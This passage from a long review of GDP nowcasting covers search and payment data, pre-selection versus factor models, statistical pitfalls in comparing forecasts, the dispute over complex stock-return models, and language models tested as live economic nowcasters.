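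Each week of the quarter had its own regression, so that the model could include whatever official data were out by then. The next table gives RMSEs for quarterly GDP growth, averaged over the 13 weeks, for ridge regression on every series and for ridge regression after pre-selection.

| Area | Period | Every series | After pre-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 2014 to early 2016 (calm) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
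| | 2017–18 (slowdown) | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| | 2008 to mid-2009 (recession) | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| United States | 2014 to early 2016 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| | 2017–18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| | 2008 to mid-2009 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Germany | 2014 to early 2016 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| | 2017–18 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| | 2008 to mid-2009 | 2.28 | 2.18 |

Outside the recession, pre-selection lowered the average error in all six comparisons. The largest reductions, 43% and 46%, were in the euro area, where the panel was six times as large. Ferrara and Simoni repeated the euro area test for 2014 to 2016 using the GDP and production figures available at the time, and the result held.

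In the euro area and the United States, the official indicators alone did about as well from 2014 to 2016 as the model that combined them with search data. Once surveys were out, the euro-area model's weekly errors were 0.16 to 0.22 with search data and 0.18 to 0.20 without. Adding search data clearly improved the predictions in Germany, and in all three areas during the 2017–18 slowdown. In the United States, the errors in 2017–18 were 0.10 to 0.17 with search data and 0.23 to 0.36 without. But each of these periods has only eight or nine quarters.

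The recession results are harder to interpret. Ferrara and Simoni concluded that forecasters need not pre-select in a recession, and that search data without any official indicators tend to predict best. Pre-selection raised the average error by 36% in the euro area, made no difference in the United States and helped slightly in Germany. Adding official data sometimes made predictions worse. In Germany, the error rose from 2.28 to 2.76 when industrial production entered the model without pre-selection in week 11.

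The sample may explain some of this. The search data began in 2004, and calculating annual growth used up the first year, so the model that nowcast the start of 2008 was estimated on only 11 quarters, none of them in a recession. Pre-selection could therefore only find series that had tracked small movements in GDP. Ferrara and Simoni also tested pre-selection in calmer periods with an equally short sample, and it still helped. The lack of an earlier recession is therefore a more likely cause than the number of quarters, though a test on six quarters is too short to be conclusive.

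### Early and late in the quarter

Turkish GDP comes out more than two months after the quarter ends, so early data should be especially valuable there. Barlas, Guler Mert and colleagues (2021), in *Big Data Information and Nowcasting*, built daily indexes of consumption and investment from the transactions of Garanti BBVA, one of Turkey's largest private banks. The consumption index adds up card payments by individuals, and the investment index adds up transfers to firms that produce machinery or buildings. In 2020 the payments in the consumption index were worth 6% of GDP.

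They combined the two indexes with 11 other series and made five monthly nowcasts for each quarter from the start of 2016 to the third quarter of 2020. Their dynamic factor model had an average absolute error of 1.92 percentage points of annual growth at the first nowcast and 1.38 at the last. The error of an autoregression was 3.7 to 3.8 points throughout. A linear bridge equation with the same data had an error of 3.46 points at the first nowcast, because it had to forecast the missing months series by series, but it matched the factor model by the third.

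Barlas and colleagues concluded that the bank data contributed significantly, and most at the start, before official figures on production, jobs and trade for the quarter were out. Some of the early accuracy also comes from the panel's two business surveys, which come out quickly.

Ferrara and Simoni's results also support the value of early data. In the first four weeks of a euro-area quarter, before any official indicator was out, pre-selected search data alone had errors of about 0.28 to 0.30 in 2014 to 2016. The model with complete information ended the quarter at 0.21. The first official indicator, a survey released in week 5, lowered the combined model's error by 30%, from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the model already included search data. In Germany the same survey made almost no difference.

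Two other tests do not fit this pattern. In the crisis quarters that Jardet and Meunier tested, the weekly factors made the first-month nowcast 6% worse and helped only from the second month. In the study of the United States and Brazil, the Google categories were more useful for later nowcasts than for earlier ones. The table shows the RMSE relative to an autoregression for the models without selection. The last column is for a nowcast made one month after the quarter ended, before GDP was published.

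| Country and data | First month | Second month | Third month | One month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, economic indicators only | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| United States, with Google categories | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Brazil, economic indicators only | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Brazil, with Google categories | 1.23 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

In both countries, the gains from search data grew as monthly figures came out, whereas they would have shrunk if speed were the only advantage. A single month of searches may be too noisy to help, while three months together contain information missing from the official series. The growth could also be due to chance, since the differences are based on 21 quarters.

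Evidence from Turkey and the euro area therefore supports the claim that fast data matter most at the start of a quarter, but not every study does. The claim is also plausible for financial data. In Cristea's survey of earlier work on the euro area, one study found that daily financial series made the nowcast more uncertain, and others found that financial series added volatility but seemed promising at the start of the quarter. In the US test of StarTime, the larger set of predictors, most of them from daily series, made the nowcasts worse.

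### Short histories

A forecaster can estimate how a series relates to GDP only over quarters in which both exist, and many high-frequency series are new. The Turkish transaction indexes began in 2015 and the test began in 2016, while most of the other series went back to 2006 or earlier. Barlas and colleagues' factor model can handle series that start late, but their bridge equations and vector autoregression need complete data, so the researchers used a statistical routine to estimate the missing years from the other series. Those estimates make up at least nine years of each transaction index and can't show what the bank data add.

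In Slovakia, the flight series began in 2019 and the cash-register series only eight weeks before the first nowcast, so the model had little or no data from normal times to learn how either series usually moves.

Jardet and Meunier avoided this problem by requiring long histories, which ruled out ship-tracking data, which began in 2009, and data on people's movements, which began in 2020. Card payment data were either confidential or expensive. Their favorable result therefore applies to long-running weekly series such as share prices and unemployment claims, and is weak evidence about the newer sources that attracted attention in the pandemic. According to Finadium, a financial trade publication, some of the card, payroll and mobility indicators that appeared then had only a few months of history.

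### Seasons and outliers

Weekly series are also hard to adjust for the time of year. The standard methods for monthly data do not work on them, since a quarter can have 12, 13 or 14 weeks and holidays move between weeks. The usual shortcut is to compare each week with the same week a year earlier, but a shock in one year then distorts the next year's growth rate. If card spending halves in March 2020 and is back to normal a year later, its annual growth in March 2021 is 100%.

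Researchers have dealt with seasonality in weekly data in different ways. Jardet and Meunier took the average weekly change over the latest four weeks, then subtracted the typical value for that month of the year. Ferrara and Simoni took growth over 52 weeks, then the change in that growth over 13 weeks. Each of these two differences doubles the variance of any noise that is independent from week to week, so together they quadruple it. Averaging the weeks of the quarter to date then removes some of the added noise. Lörinc entered several weekly series, including tolls and flights, as logarithms of their levels with no seasonal adjustment, which may be another reason for the poor result. Lörinc lists overly volatile data, inappropriate adjustments and the removal of seasonal and holiday effects among the possible causes.

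A single extreme value can dominate the estimates of any model that assumes normal errors. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella address this in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity* with a Bayesian dynamic factor model that produces daily estimates. According to Finadium, the model allows for occasional extreme observations and for slow changes in each series' average and volatility. It also lets series respond to the same shock at different speeds, which suits spending data that react within days and employment data that take months.

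### Changing users

Official statistics aim to cover the same population every month, while search and payment data cover whoever uses the service, and that group changes. Garanti BBVA's records include about a quarter of the firms in the relevant sectors. Barlas and colleagues reweighted the bank's figures for goods and services by their shares in official household consumption, and did the same for the components of investment. This corrects for customers who spend an unusually large share on services, for instance, but not for customers who time their spending differently from other Turks, or for growth that comes from winning customers from another bank.

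Google's data have similar problems. Internet access spread during the sample years, and Ferrara and Simoni say they assume this did not change the quality of the data. Google calculates its public figures from a sample of searches, so the same request can return different numbers on different days. The differences are small for broad categories, and Bantis and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between downloads. Google also assigns searches to categories with an algorithm it does not publish.

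Google changed how it collects search data and identifies where searches come from in January 2011 and January 2016, and both changes left abrupt breaks in the series. Bantis and colleagues removed the breaks by rescaling the later figures, using the ratio of the averages just before and just after each change. A forecaster needs some months of data after a change to make this correction, and until then cannot tell the break from a real change in the economy.

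## Why studies of the same question disagree

Jardet and Meunier found that weekly data cut the errors of world GDP nowcasts by 24% to 29% in crises. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, summing up other nowcasting research, write that daily and weekly indicators don't help in normal times or in recessions. Such contradictions are common, and many come from the design of the tests. Studies differ in which quarters they include, which version of the data they use, how many models they try and who chose the panel.

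### One quarter can decide the ranking

Suppose that model A misses GDP growth by 0.3 points in each of 39 quarters and by 6 points in one crisis quarter. Model B misses by 0.4 points in each of the 39 quarters and by 4 points in the crisis.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all 40 quarters | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| RMSE without the crisis quarter | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average absolute error, all 40 quarters | 0.44 | 0.49 |

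Model B has the lower RMSE although it is less accurate than model A in 39 of the 40 quarters. The remaining quarter, the crisis, accounts for 91% of model A's total squared error. Model A's squared error is 0.07 lower than model B's in each ordinary quarter but 20 higher in the crisis, so model A would need 286 ordinary quarters, more than 70 years, to offset the crisis.

Whether the Dutch central bank's model beat professional analysts depended on three quarters. In *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025) found that, for nowcasts made in the third month of the quarter, the analysts' RMSE was 33% smaller than the model's over the full sample but 43% larger when the first three quarters of 2020 were left out. The advantage of models that combine factors with selected series also came from the pandemic.

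Leaving out the crisis is not neutral either, because a central bank may need its nowcast most in a crisis, and the analysts did know about the lockdowns. A study can report results with and without the crisis, and can also plot the running total of the difference in squared errors, as van Rooijen and colleagues do, to show when each lead arose.

### Figures that nobody had at the time

Many tests are "pseudo-real-time", meaning that the researcher takes today's data file and, for each past date, deletes whatever the agencies had not yet published. Van Rooijen and colleagues did this with data they downloaded on 26 January 2024, assuming the same release calendar throughout. The gaps in such data are realistic, but the numbers include revisions made months or years later. A real-time test uses vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on each date.

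Revised figures make heavily revised series, such as industrial production, look more useful than they were at the time. Business surveys are seldom revised much, so they gain little from this. Van Rooijen and colleagues argue that factor models are robust to the problem because revision errors are mostly specific to individual series and may cancel out. If the first figures contain independent errors with variance 1, the error in an average of 50 series has variance 0.02. With only two series the variance is 0.5, so averaging protects short lists much less. A pseudo-real-time test, which uses revised figures, hides that weakness and probably makes selection look better than it is. The errors also don't cancel when an agency revises many series together, for instance after updating its seasonal adjustment.

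Search data are also hard to evaluate. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues point out that Google keeps changing its algorithms, so the past values a researcher downloads today differ from those a forecaster could have seen. A true real-time test therefore requires saved copies of the old downloads. Ferrara and Simoni reported gains from search data for GDP, while a study of US unemployment insurance claims found none, even in the pandemic.

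### What 13 or 40 quarters can show

Researchers usually judge whether a lead could be luck with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each quarter t, they calculate

dₜ = (error of model A)² − (error of model B)²,

then divide the average of d by its standard error. If the models are equally accurate, the result should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The standard error has to allow for correlation between neighboring quarters.

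In the example above, d is −0.07 in 39 quarters and 20 in the crisis. Its average is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.50, so the statistic is 0.86. Model B's RMSE is 25% lower, but the difference is far from significant. If two models tied in every quarter but one, the statistic would be exactly 1 no matter how large the gap is in that quarter, because an extreme value raises the average and the standard error in the same proportion.

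Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of equally accurate models and recorded how large a gap in measured accuracy arose by chance only 5% of the time. The table converts some of those gaps into the percentage by which one model's RMSE is lower than the other's. Each model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next. The columns differ in how strongly the two models' errors are correlated with each other.

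| Test quarters | Correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 26% |
| 20 | 34% | 19% |
| 40 | 25% | 14% |
| 80 | 19% | 10% |
| 160 | 13% | 7% |

The right-hand column is often more realistic, since two sensible models tend to err in the same direction in the same quarters. Interpolating for the 13 quarters of the Chinese test gives a threshold between 24% and 40%, but the best lasso led the bridge equation by 11%. Even with 40 quarters, most reported gains from changing the method or the panel would fall below the threshold. The thresholds apply to the measured gap, so a model whose true advantage equals the threshold would pass only about half the time. An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

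The thresholds assume normal errors. With fatter tails, the 25% threshold for 40 quarters rises to 29%. In short samples, the usual critical values for the Diebold–Mariano test can be unreliable because the standard error is a rough estimate. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, derive critical values that allow for this. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test also loses power as the differences become more strongly correlated over time. A model that leads for several years in a row therefore has fewer independent wins than it seems to.

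Results can also depend on when in the quarter researchers compare the models. *Horizon confidence sets* (Fosten and Gutknecht, 2021) compares two models at every point in the quarter and rules out a model only at the points where it is clearly worse. A bootstrap that resamples blocks of quarters estimates how big the largest gap across all points would be by chance. The paper compares the New York Fed's factor method with an autoregression and finds no substantial difference for US GDP growth or consumption. For investment and government spending, it identifies the point at which one model overtook the other.

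### Do errors fall as data arrive?

A nowcaster can also test a model without a rival. An ideal forecaster's expected squared error can't rise as information accumulates, so if a model's errors grow during the quarter, the model is using the new data badly. Fosten and Gutknecht (2020), in *Testing Nowcast Monotonicity with Estimated Factors*, built a formal test on this idea:

1. List every moment at which new data come out. For US GDP they counted 53, from the first day of the quarter to the GDP release about 118 days later.
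2. Calculate the model's average squared error at each moment over the test quarters.
3. For every pair of moments, subtract the earlier error from the later one. With 53 moments there are 1,378 pairs.
4. Take the largest increase and compare it with the largest that chance would produce, which a bootstrap estimates by giving random weights to blocks of quarters.

Comparing every pair of moments matters because errors can rise in steps too small to detect individually. In simulations with 67 test quarters, the full test detected a slow rise about 70% of the time, versus about 45% for a version that compared only neighboring moments.

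Fosten and Gutknecht applied the test to a model with four factors from 62 monthly series, using data from 1978 to early 2016. The mean squared error for GDP growth fell from about 0.35 to below 0.25 over the quarter, with no significant increase at any point. For government spending, the error rose from 0.5 to more than 0.65. That rise was significant at the 5% level in three of the five ways they split the sample, and they suggest that the model is wrong for this component. More data made the nowcast of government spending worse, presumably because factors that track private activity contain little information about public spending.

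A poor model can pass this test as long as its errors shrink. The test also holds the panel fixed, so it cannot show how many series to include.

### The best of many attempts

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute much of the Diebold–Mariano test's popularity to its use in comparing models, since few survey forecasts are available to compare. But a researcher can rerun a model with different settings until it does well, which is impossible with a survey taken years ago.

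Luck alone can then produce gains as large as those researchers report. Ashley's simulations imply that, over 40 test quarters, the measured RMSE of a model exactly as good as the benchmark will typically differ from the benchmark's by about 7%. This assumes that the model's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the benchmark's and are uncorrelated over time. If the models' results are independent, the best of five such models should beat the benchmark by about 8%, and the best of 20 by about 13%. Luck produces smaller gains among variants of a single method, because their results are similar.

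Researchers can vary the length of the estimation window. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi (2011) warn that trying several windows and reporting the best is a form of data snooping, and they propose tests that cover a wide range of windows at once. Researchers can also try several start dates for the test period and report the best. For studies that try many models, Halbert White's "reality check" (2000) compares the best model's lead over a benchmark with the largest lead that chance would produce among all the models tried.

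### How much the panel matters beside other choices

Van Rooijen and colleagues reported their search openly, so the effect of panel size can be compared with the effects of their other choices. The table lists the 3% penalty for the largest Dutch panel beside those other effects, which they estimated by regression across 360 versions of the model. The figure for surveys comes from the 2024 version of the study.

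| Choice | Change in squared error |
|---|---|
| 129 monthly series instead of 24 | 3% higher |
| Adding quarterly series | no improvement |
| Including business and consumer surveys | 21% lower |
| More than one factor | up to 17% lower |
| Leaving outliers uncorrected | up to 37% higher |
| Predicting in the third month of a quarter instead of the first | 9% lower |
| Nowcasting instead of forecasting a quarter ahead | 25% lower |
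| Estimating after the quarter has ended | 39% lower |

The treatment of outliers mattered up to twelve times as much as the number of series, and the kind of data also mattered far more than the amount. Two studies that use the same panel but treat outliers differently could therefore disagree more than two studies with panels of 24 and 129 series.

The largest effects of factors and outliers each apply to one type of prediction. The 17% is for estimates made after the quarter has ended, and the 37% is for forecasts a quarter ahead, excluding the 2020 crisis. Before the pandemic, extra factors made hardly any difference. The regression also estimates a single average effect for each choice, whatever the other settings. It would therefore miss the pattern the oversampling argument predicts, in which a large panel helps only a model with several factors.

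The regression's dependent variable is the logarithm of the squared error, so halving a miss from 6 points to 3 counts the same as halving one from 0.4 to 0.2. On that scale, model B in the earlier example is 72% worse than model A, although its mean squared error is 44% lower.

The researchers chose their final model, with three factors and 67 series, using the same quarters on which they compared it with other models. Even so, the RMSE of a simple autoregression was at most 6% larger for nowcasts before the pandemic, and the difference was not statistically significant.

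### Panels that experts chose first

Researchers who compare "all the data" with a selection usually start from a dataset that someone has already selected. According to Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board tailored the panel of about 200 series in Giannone, Reichlin and Small's original model. Other researchers look for "market-moving" indicators. Bloomberg, for example, rates each data release by the share of its users who have set an alert for it.

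Van Rooijen and colleagues used those ratings for their smallest panel and added indicators similar to those in an earlier small panel. Dutch consumer prices scored 94.7, the survey of manufacturers' purchasing managers 90 and exports 5.3. Van Dijk and colleagues say that in-house expertise and previous research also guided the larger panels, and they leave selection by algorithm to future work.

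The good result for 24 series came from series that experts had already picked. Supporters of selection can cite it as proof that a short list is enough, while supporters of factor models can reply that the model condensed all 24. The result doesn't show what would happen with 24 series picked by the lasso, or with 129 series that nobody had screened. Ratings from recent years also contain hindsight, since users set alerts for releases that have proved useful.

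The same screening makes methods look more alike than they are. If experts have already removed the useless series, the lasso has little left to remove and the principal components contain little noise. Fosten and Gutknecht chose their 62 series to resemble a medium-sized panel, because earlier work had found that factors from the largest panels nowcast GDP less well. Their results for GDP might have been different if they had included the series they left out.

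### A test that could separate the three positions

A fair test would start with a broad panel assembled by a fixed rule, such as including every series available in archived vintages at the first test date. Researchers would then repeatedly draw random panels of 25, 100 and 400 series from it. They would separately test a panel that experts chose before the first test date, to measure the value of the experts' judgment.

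Researchers would fit a factor model, a sparse regression and a model with targeted factors to each panel, treating lags, publication delays and outliers the same way in all three. At each date, they would choose the number of factors, the penalty and the number of selected series using only past vintages. They would publish the list of models before seeing any results, then report scores for every model, both for all quarters and for calm quarters separately.

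The three positions predict different outcomes:

| Position | Expected result as the panel grows from 25 to 400 series |
|---|---|
| Condense everything | The factor model's error falls or stays flat |
| Select a few series | The factor model's error rises, and the sparse regression overtakes it |
| Target, then condense | Targeted factors hold their accuracy and beat both rivals in the largest panels |

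Adding columns of random numbers to the real panels would show how much useless series worsen each method's predictions. Real series that move together for reasons unrelated to GDP, such as share prices from one foreign industry, would be a harder test, because their common movement can look like a factor.

One country doesn't have enough quarters of data for this. Twenty countries with 40 quarters each would give 800 results, but these wouldn't be independent, because global shocks hit many countries at once. If the differences between two models' squared errors had a correlation of 0.3 across countries, the 800 results would carry about as much information as 120 independent quarters. By Ashley's figures, that is enough to detect a gap in RMSE of roughly 8% to 15%.

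## Whether more information harms other kinds of prediction

Researchers can test the effect of extra information more cleanly in other fields than in GDP nowcasting. A psychologist can give the same person five facts and then forty, and compare the predictions. Finance researchers can test models with thousands of variables on nearly a century of monthly stock returns.

### People given more cues

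Paul Slovic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who estimate horses' chances. Each handicapper chose the variables he considered most useful from a list of 88, then predicted 40 races with his top 5, 10, 20 and 40. According to Collins, in *Additional information*, the handicappers were right 17% of the time with both a smaller set and all 40 variables, but their confidence rose from 24% to over 30%. With more variables, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed the same.

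Eight people predicted 40 races each, giving 320 predictions at each level, so a success rate of 17% has a standard error of at least two percentage points. The experiment shows that confidence rose more than accuracy, but it cannot rule out a small gain or loss in accuracy.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found the same gap between confidence and accuracy in three studies. In one, college football experts predicted the results of games, and their confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for their limited ability to combine many facts. These results are evidence of overconfidence, but they don't show that more information made the predictions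 worse.

Accuracy did fall in the basketball experiments in *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007). All participants predicted professional games from statistics such as the teams' records, and some also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made fans more confident but less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and favored familiar teams. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

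A team's name is informative, and knowing it would not make an ideal forecaster's predictions worse. The fans did worse because they gave the name too much weight.

More information does not always have this effect on people. In *The Effects of Amount of Information Provided and Feedback of Results*, a 1965 experiment with 60 subjects, accuracy and confidence both rose with the amount of information. The subjects considered the information insufficient for 40% of their correct answers.

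### Why error can fall again in very large models

The prediction error of least squares can fall again once coefficients outnumber observations, if the forecaster picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data exactly. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, and they call the method ridgeless regression because it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero.

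Suppose that P uncorrelated Gaussian predictors contain all the signal and that the forecaster has T observations, with P larger than T. If the forecaster uses the smallest coefficients that fit the sample perfectly, noise in the sample adds σ²T/(P − T − 1) to the expected squared error. The fit also misses an average share 1 − T/P of the signal, because T observations can determine only T of the P dimensions of the coefficients. The table gives both quantities for 80 quarters.

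| Predictors | Error added by noise in the sample, as a share of σ² | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 103% | 0% |
| 90 | 889% | 11% |
| 160 | 101% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 80% |
| 800 | 11% | 90% |
| 8,000 | 1% | 99% |

With more predictors, the same fit spreads over more coefficients, so each one is smaller and noise adds less error to the forecast. But the forecast also moves closer to the target's historical average. By these formulas, ridgeless regression beats that average only if the predictors explain at least 91% of the target's variance when there are 90 predictors, 67% when there are 160 and 56% when there are 400. The required share approaches one half as the number of predictors grows.

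The answer changes when predictors share common factors, because correlated predictors reinforce each other while noise does not. In *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied a target and a large panel that both depend on a few common factors. They proved that ridgeless regression with added columns of pure noise becomes as accurate, in large samples, as a forecast from the true factors. This result does not require strong factors.

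The noise columns work as a ridge penalty. Ridgeless regression makes its forecast from the T × T table XX′, which measures how similar each pair of past periods is. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers with variance 1 adds about 1,000 to every diagonal entry of this table and, on average, nothing to the others. A ridge penalty of 1,000 makes this change exactly. A forecaster can get the same benefit with less computation by using the penalty itself. Too many noise columns, like too large a penalty, shrink the forecast to the average.

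### The dispute over stock returns

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple models. They started with 15 monthly predictors of the US market, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. From these they made up to 12,000 new variables, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the 15. A linear regression on enough of these variables can approximate almost any curved relationship.

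Kelly, Malamud and Zhou estimated the regression on only the latest 12 months, predicted the next month's return and invested in proportion to the prediction. In their theory, adding variables improves the approximation and so raises the expected return. The strategy's volatility peaks when there are as many variables as observations, then falls. Their presentation *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022) reports an annual Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by its volatility, of about 0.4 for the largest models. Their paper *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022) reports the same pattern in every asset class they tried, even with fewer than 20 observations.

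They advise using the largest model a computer can handle, built from all the plausibly relevant predictors, but they say this does not justify adding arbitrary ones.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that 12,000 variables and 12 months of data reduce to something much simpler. When a ridgeless regression has more variables than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the past returns in the sample. The weight on each month depends on how closely that month's predictors resemble today's. With this many random variables, the similarity of two months is approximately

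exp(−2D),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between their 15 original predictors. A month with D = 0.1 has a similarity of 0.82, and one with D = 0.5 has 0.37. The regression then adjusts the weights for how similar the past months are to one another.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, and trading on it is a momentum strategy. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy sells shares in turbulent times. With decades of data, the method could find distant months that resembled the present, but a 12-month window contains only recent ones.

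Nagel tested this by adding a component to the returns that made them tend to reverse. The strategy still followed momentum and lost money, so the regression had not learned from the data that momentum was profitable. Nagel also scrambled the 15 predictors to remove most of their predictive content while keeping their persistence and volatility, and the strategy did almost as well as before.

In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found double descent in the same data but no gain over the average return of the previous 12 months. The table gives their Sharpe ratios.

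| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Investing in proportion to the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 variables, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 variables, the penalty Kelly and colleagues preferred | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 variables, penalty set by cross-validation | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Cross-validation chose the largest available penalty in 48% of the months. Guo and colleagues measure a model's real size by its effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the ridge weights dᵢ/(dᵢ + penalty) plus one for the intercept. The median was 2.5 for the cross-validated model with 12,000 variables. They also replaced the predictors 100 times with blocks of data from other periods, and the Sharpe ratio from the real predictors ranked at only the 33rd percentile of the results.

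Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that such challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. Part of the disagreement is about the intercept, which the original model omitted. According to lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud left it out deliberately because a model with an intercept ends up following momentum. Guo and colleagues answer that the original variables did not average zero, so the model followed the 12-month average anyway, and its forecasting power vanished once they centered the variables. Both sides accept that momentum can dominate such a model, but they disagree about whether the model has any forecasting power beyond momentum.

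Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi raised a different objection in *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World* (2025). They study predictors measured with error, a problem nowcasters also have with first releases and search data. According to the Oxford-Man Institute's summary of the paper, the accuracy of return predictions keeps falling as this noise increases, and falls fastest at first. If the forecaster observes only some of the relevant factors, adding more improves the portfolio up to a point and then makes it worse.

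The first bit of noise in a predictor reduces its explanatory power the most. If a single predictor has variance 1 and is measured with error of variance v, the share of the target's variance that it explains is multiplied by 1/(1 + v). An error variance of 0.5 removes a third of the explained share, and the next 0.5 removes another sixth. According to the lecture slides, Kelly and Malamud reply that the result is a special case of their theory and that enough noise would make any model fail.

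Nagel's reversal test is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it changes the true pattern and shows that the forecasts do not change with it. The result applies to 12-month samples, not to large models in general. A model's failure to beat an average also doesn't prove that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) starts from the same ridge method and derives a lower bound on how much true predictability a model misses when its data are limited.

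Sparse and dense models also perform differently at this scale. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares a dense method, ridgeless regression, with a sparse one, basis pursuit. Of all the coefficients that fit the data perfectly, basis pursuit picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. With 180 months of data, basis pursuit eventually earned the higher Sharpe ratio as the number of variables grew. But it was still behind at 180,000 variables, or 1,000 per month of data, so which method does better depends on how many variables the researcher uses.

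### Language models as nowcasters

A language model can gather information by searching the web. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on hourly nowcasts of 16 US statistics, including GDP, inflation, payrolls and home sales. It scored only nowcasts made before the official release, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

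The score gives more weight to statistics that move share prices. A score of zero matches the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, and a positive score beats it. For statistics covering November 2025 to March 2026, GPT-5 roughly matched the median with a score of 0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B scored about −0.03, and Qwen3-80B scored −0.12.

All four models had the same prompt and could search the same web, so access to information does not explain these differences. On 8 April, a report on gasoline stocks and the minutes of the Federal Reserve's March meeting both pointed to higher inflation. GPT-5 raised its nowcast of March inflation from about 2.7% to about 3% that day, and its last nowcast matched the official figure of 3.3%. Qwen3-80B kept its nowcast at 2.7%.

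From 9 July to 7 August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One only searched the web, and another also had a plug-in for financial analysis. The third was a team of agents, in which one researched each figure, another checked it independently, and the last reconciled the two. In the table, a surprise is the gap between a figure and the economists' median, divided by the usual size of that gap for the statistic.

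| Version | Score | Average size of the predicted surprise | Surprises with the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | −0.080 | 0.97 | 38% |
| With the financial plug-in | −0.055 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Team with a checker | 0.020 | 0.26 | 54% |

Actual surprises averaged 0.62. The plug-in's gain over plain search was not statistically significant. It cut the relative error from 0.40 to 0.21 for the half of the releases that move share prices most, but raised it from 0.53 to 0.64 for the other half, and it produced the worst single miss of the comparison. The plug-in ran without the paid data that some of its tools need, so a full version might do better.

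The team made an average of 173 web searches per run, yet it departed least from the economists' median. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reconciling two independent estimates shrinks the predicted surprises. They also show when shrinking helps. Let κ be the size of the predicted surprises relative to the outcomes, and φ the correlation between the two. The squared error, as a share of the error from simply copying the economists' median, is

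1 + κ² − 2κφ,

so a model beats the median only if κ is less than 2φ. For the team, κ was 0.10 and φ was 0.25. For the other two versions φ was slightly negative, so no amount of shrinking would have made them better than the median.

These results come from about a month of releases and one live run of each version. The team's lead over plain search was significant when the researchers scored the predicted surprises directly, but not on the main score in the table.

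### How far the comparison with nowcasting goes

In all three fields, extra information did harm when the forecaster gave it the wrong weight. Basketball fans misjudged how much a familiar name should count. The stock-return regression used only 12 months of data to estimate weights for thousands of variables. Nowcasting is closer to the second case, since 80 quarters are too few to learn how reliable each of 100 indicators is.

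Factor models that count near-copies of a series as separate evidence produce overly narrow confidence intervals, which resemble human overconfidence. But a Kalman filter computes the weight on each series from its past noise, so a preference for a particular team doesn't affect the weights. The handicappers also chose their own variables, best first, so their later ones were probably the least useful, whereas the series in an automatic panel aren't ordered this way.

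A more basic difference between the stock-return models and a growing nowcasting panel is that the models' 12,000 variables are all transformations of the same 15 series, so adding variables adds parameters but no new information. Adding 272 categories of Google searches to a nowcast adds 272 new sources of noise, some of it shared across categories. Heavy shrinkage also loses little accuracy for stock returns, because the historical average is hard to beat. For GDP, it would discard surveys and production figures that do predict growth, and the loss of accuracy would be greatest in a recession, when growth is furthest from its average.

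A language model does not estimate the weights it gives to information from past quarters of GDP, so the formula for how much error each estimated coefficient adds does not apply to it. Researchers also cannot easily test those weights on past quarters, because the model may have memorized the published figures. They have to wait for new releases, and there are only four first estimates of GDP a year.
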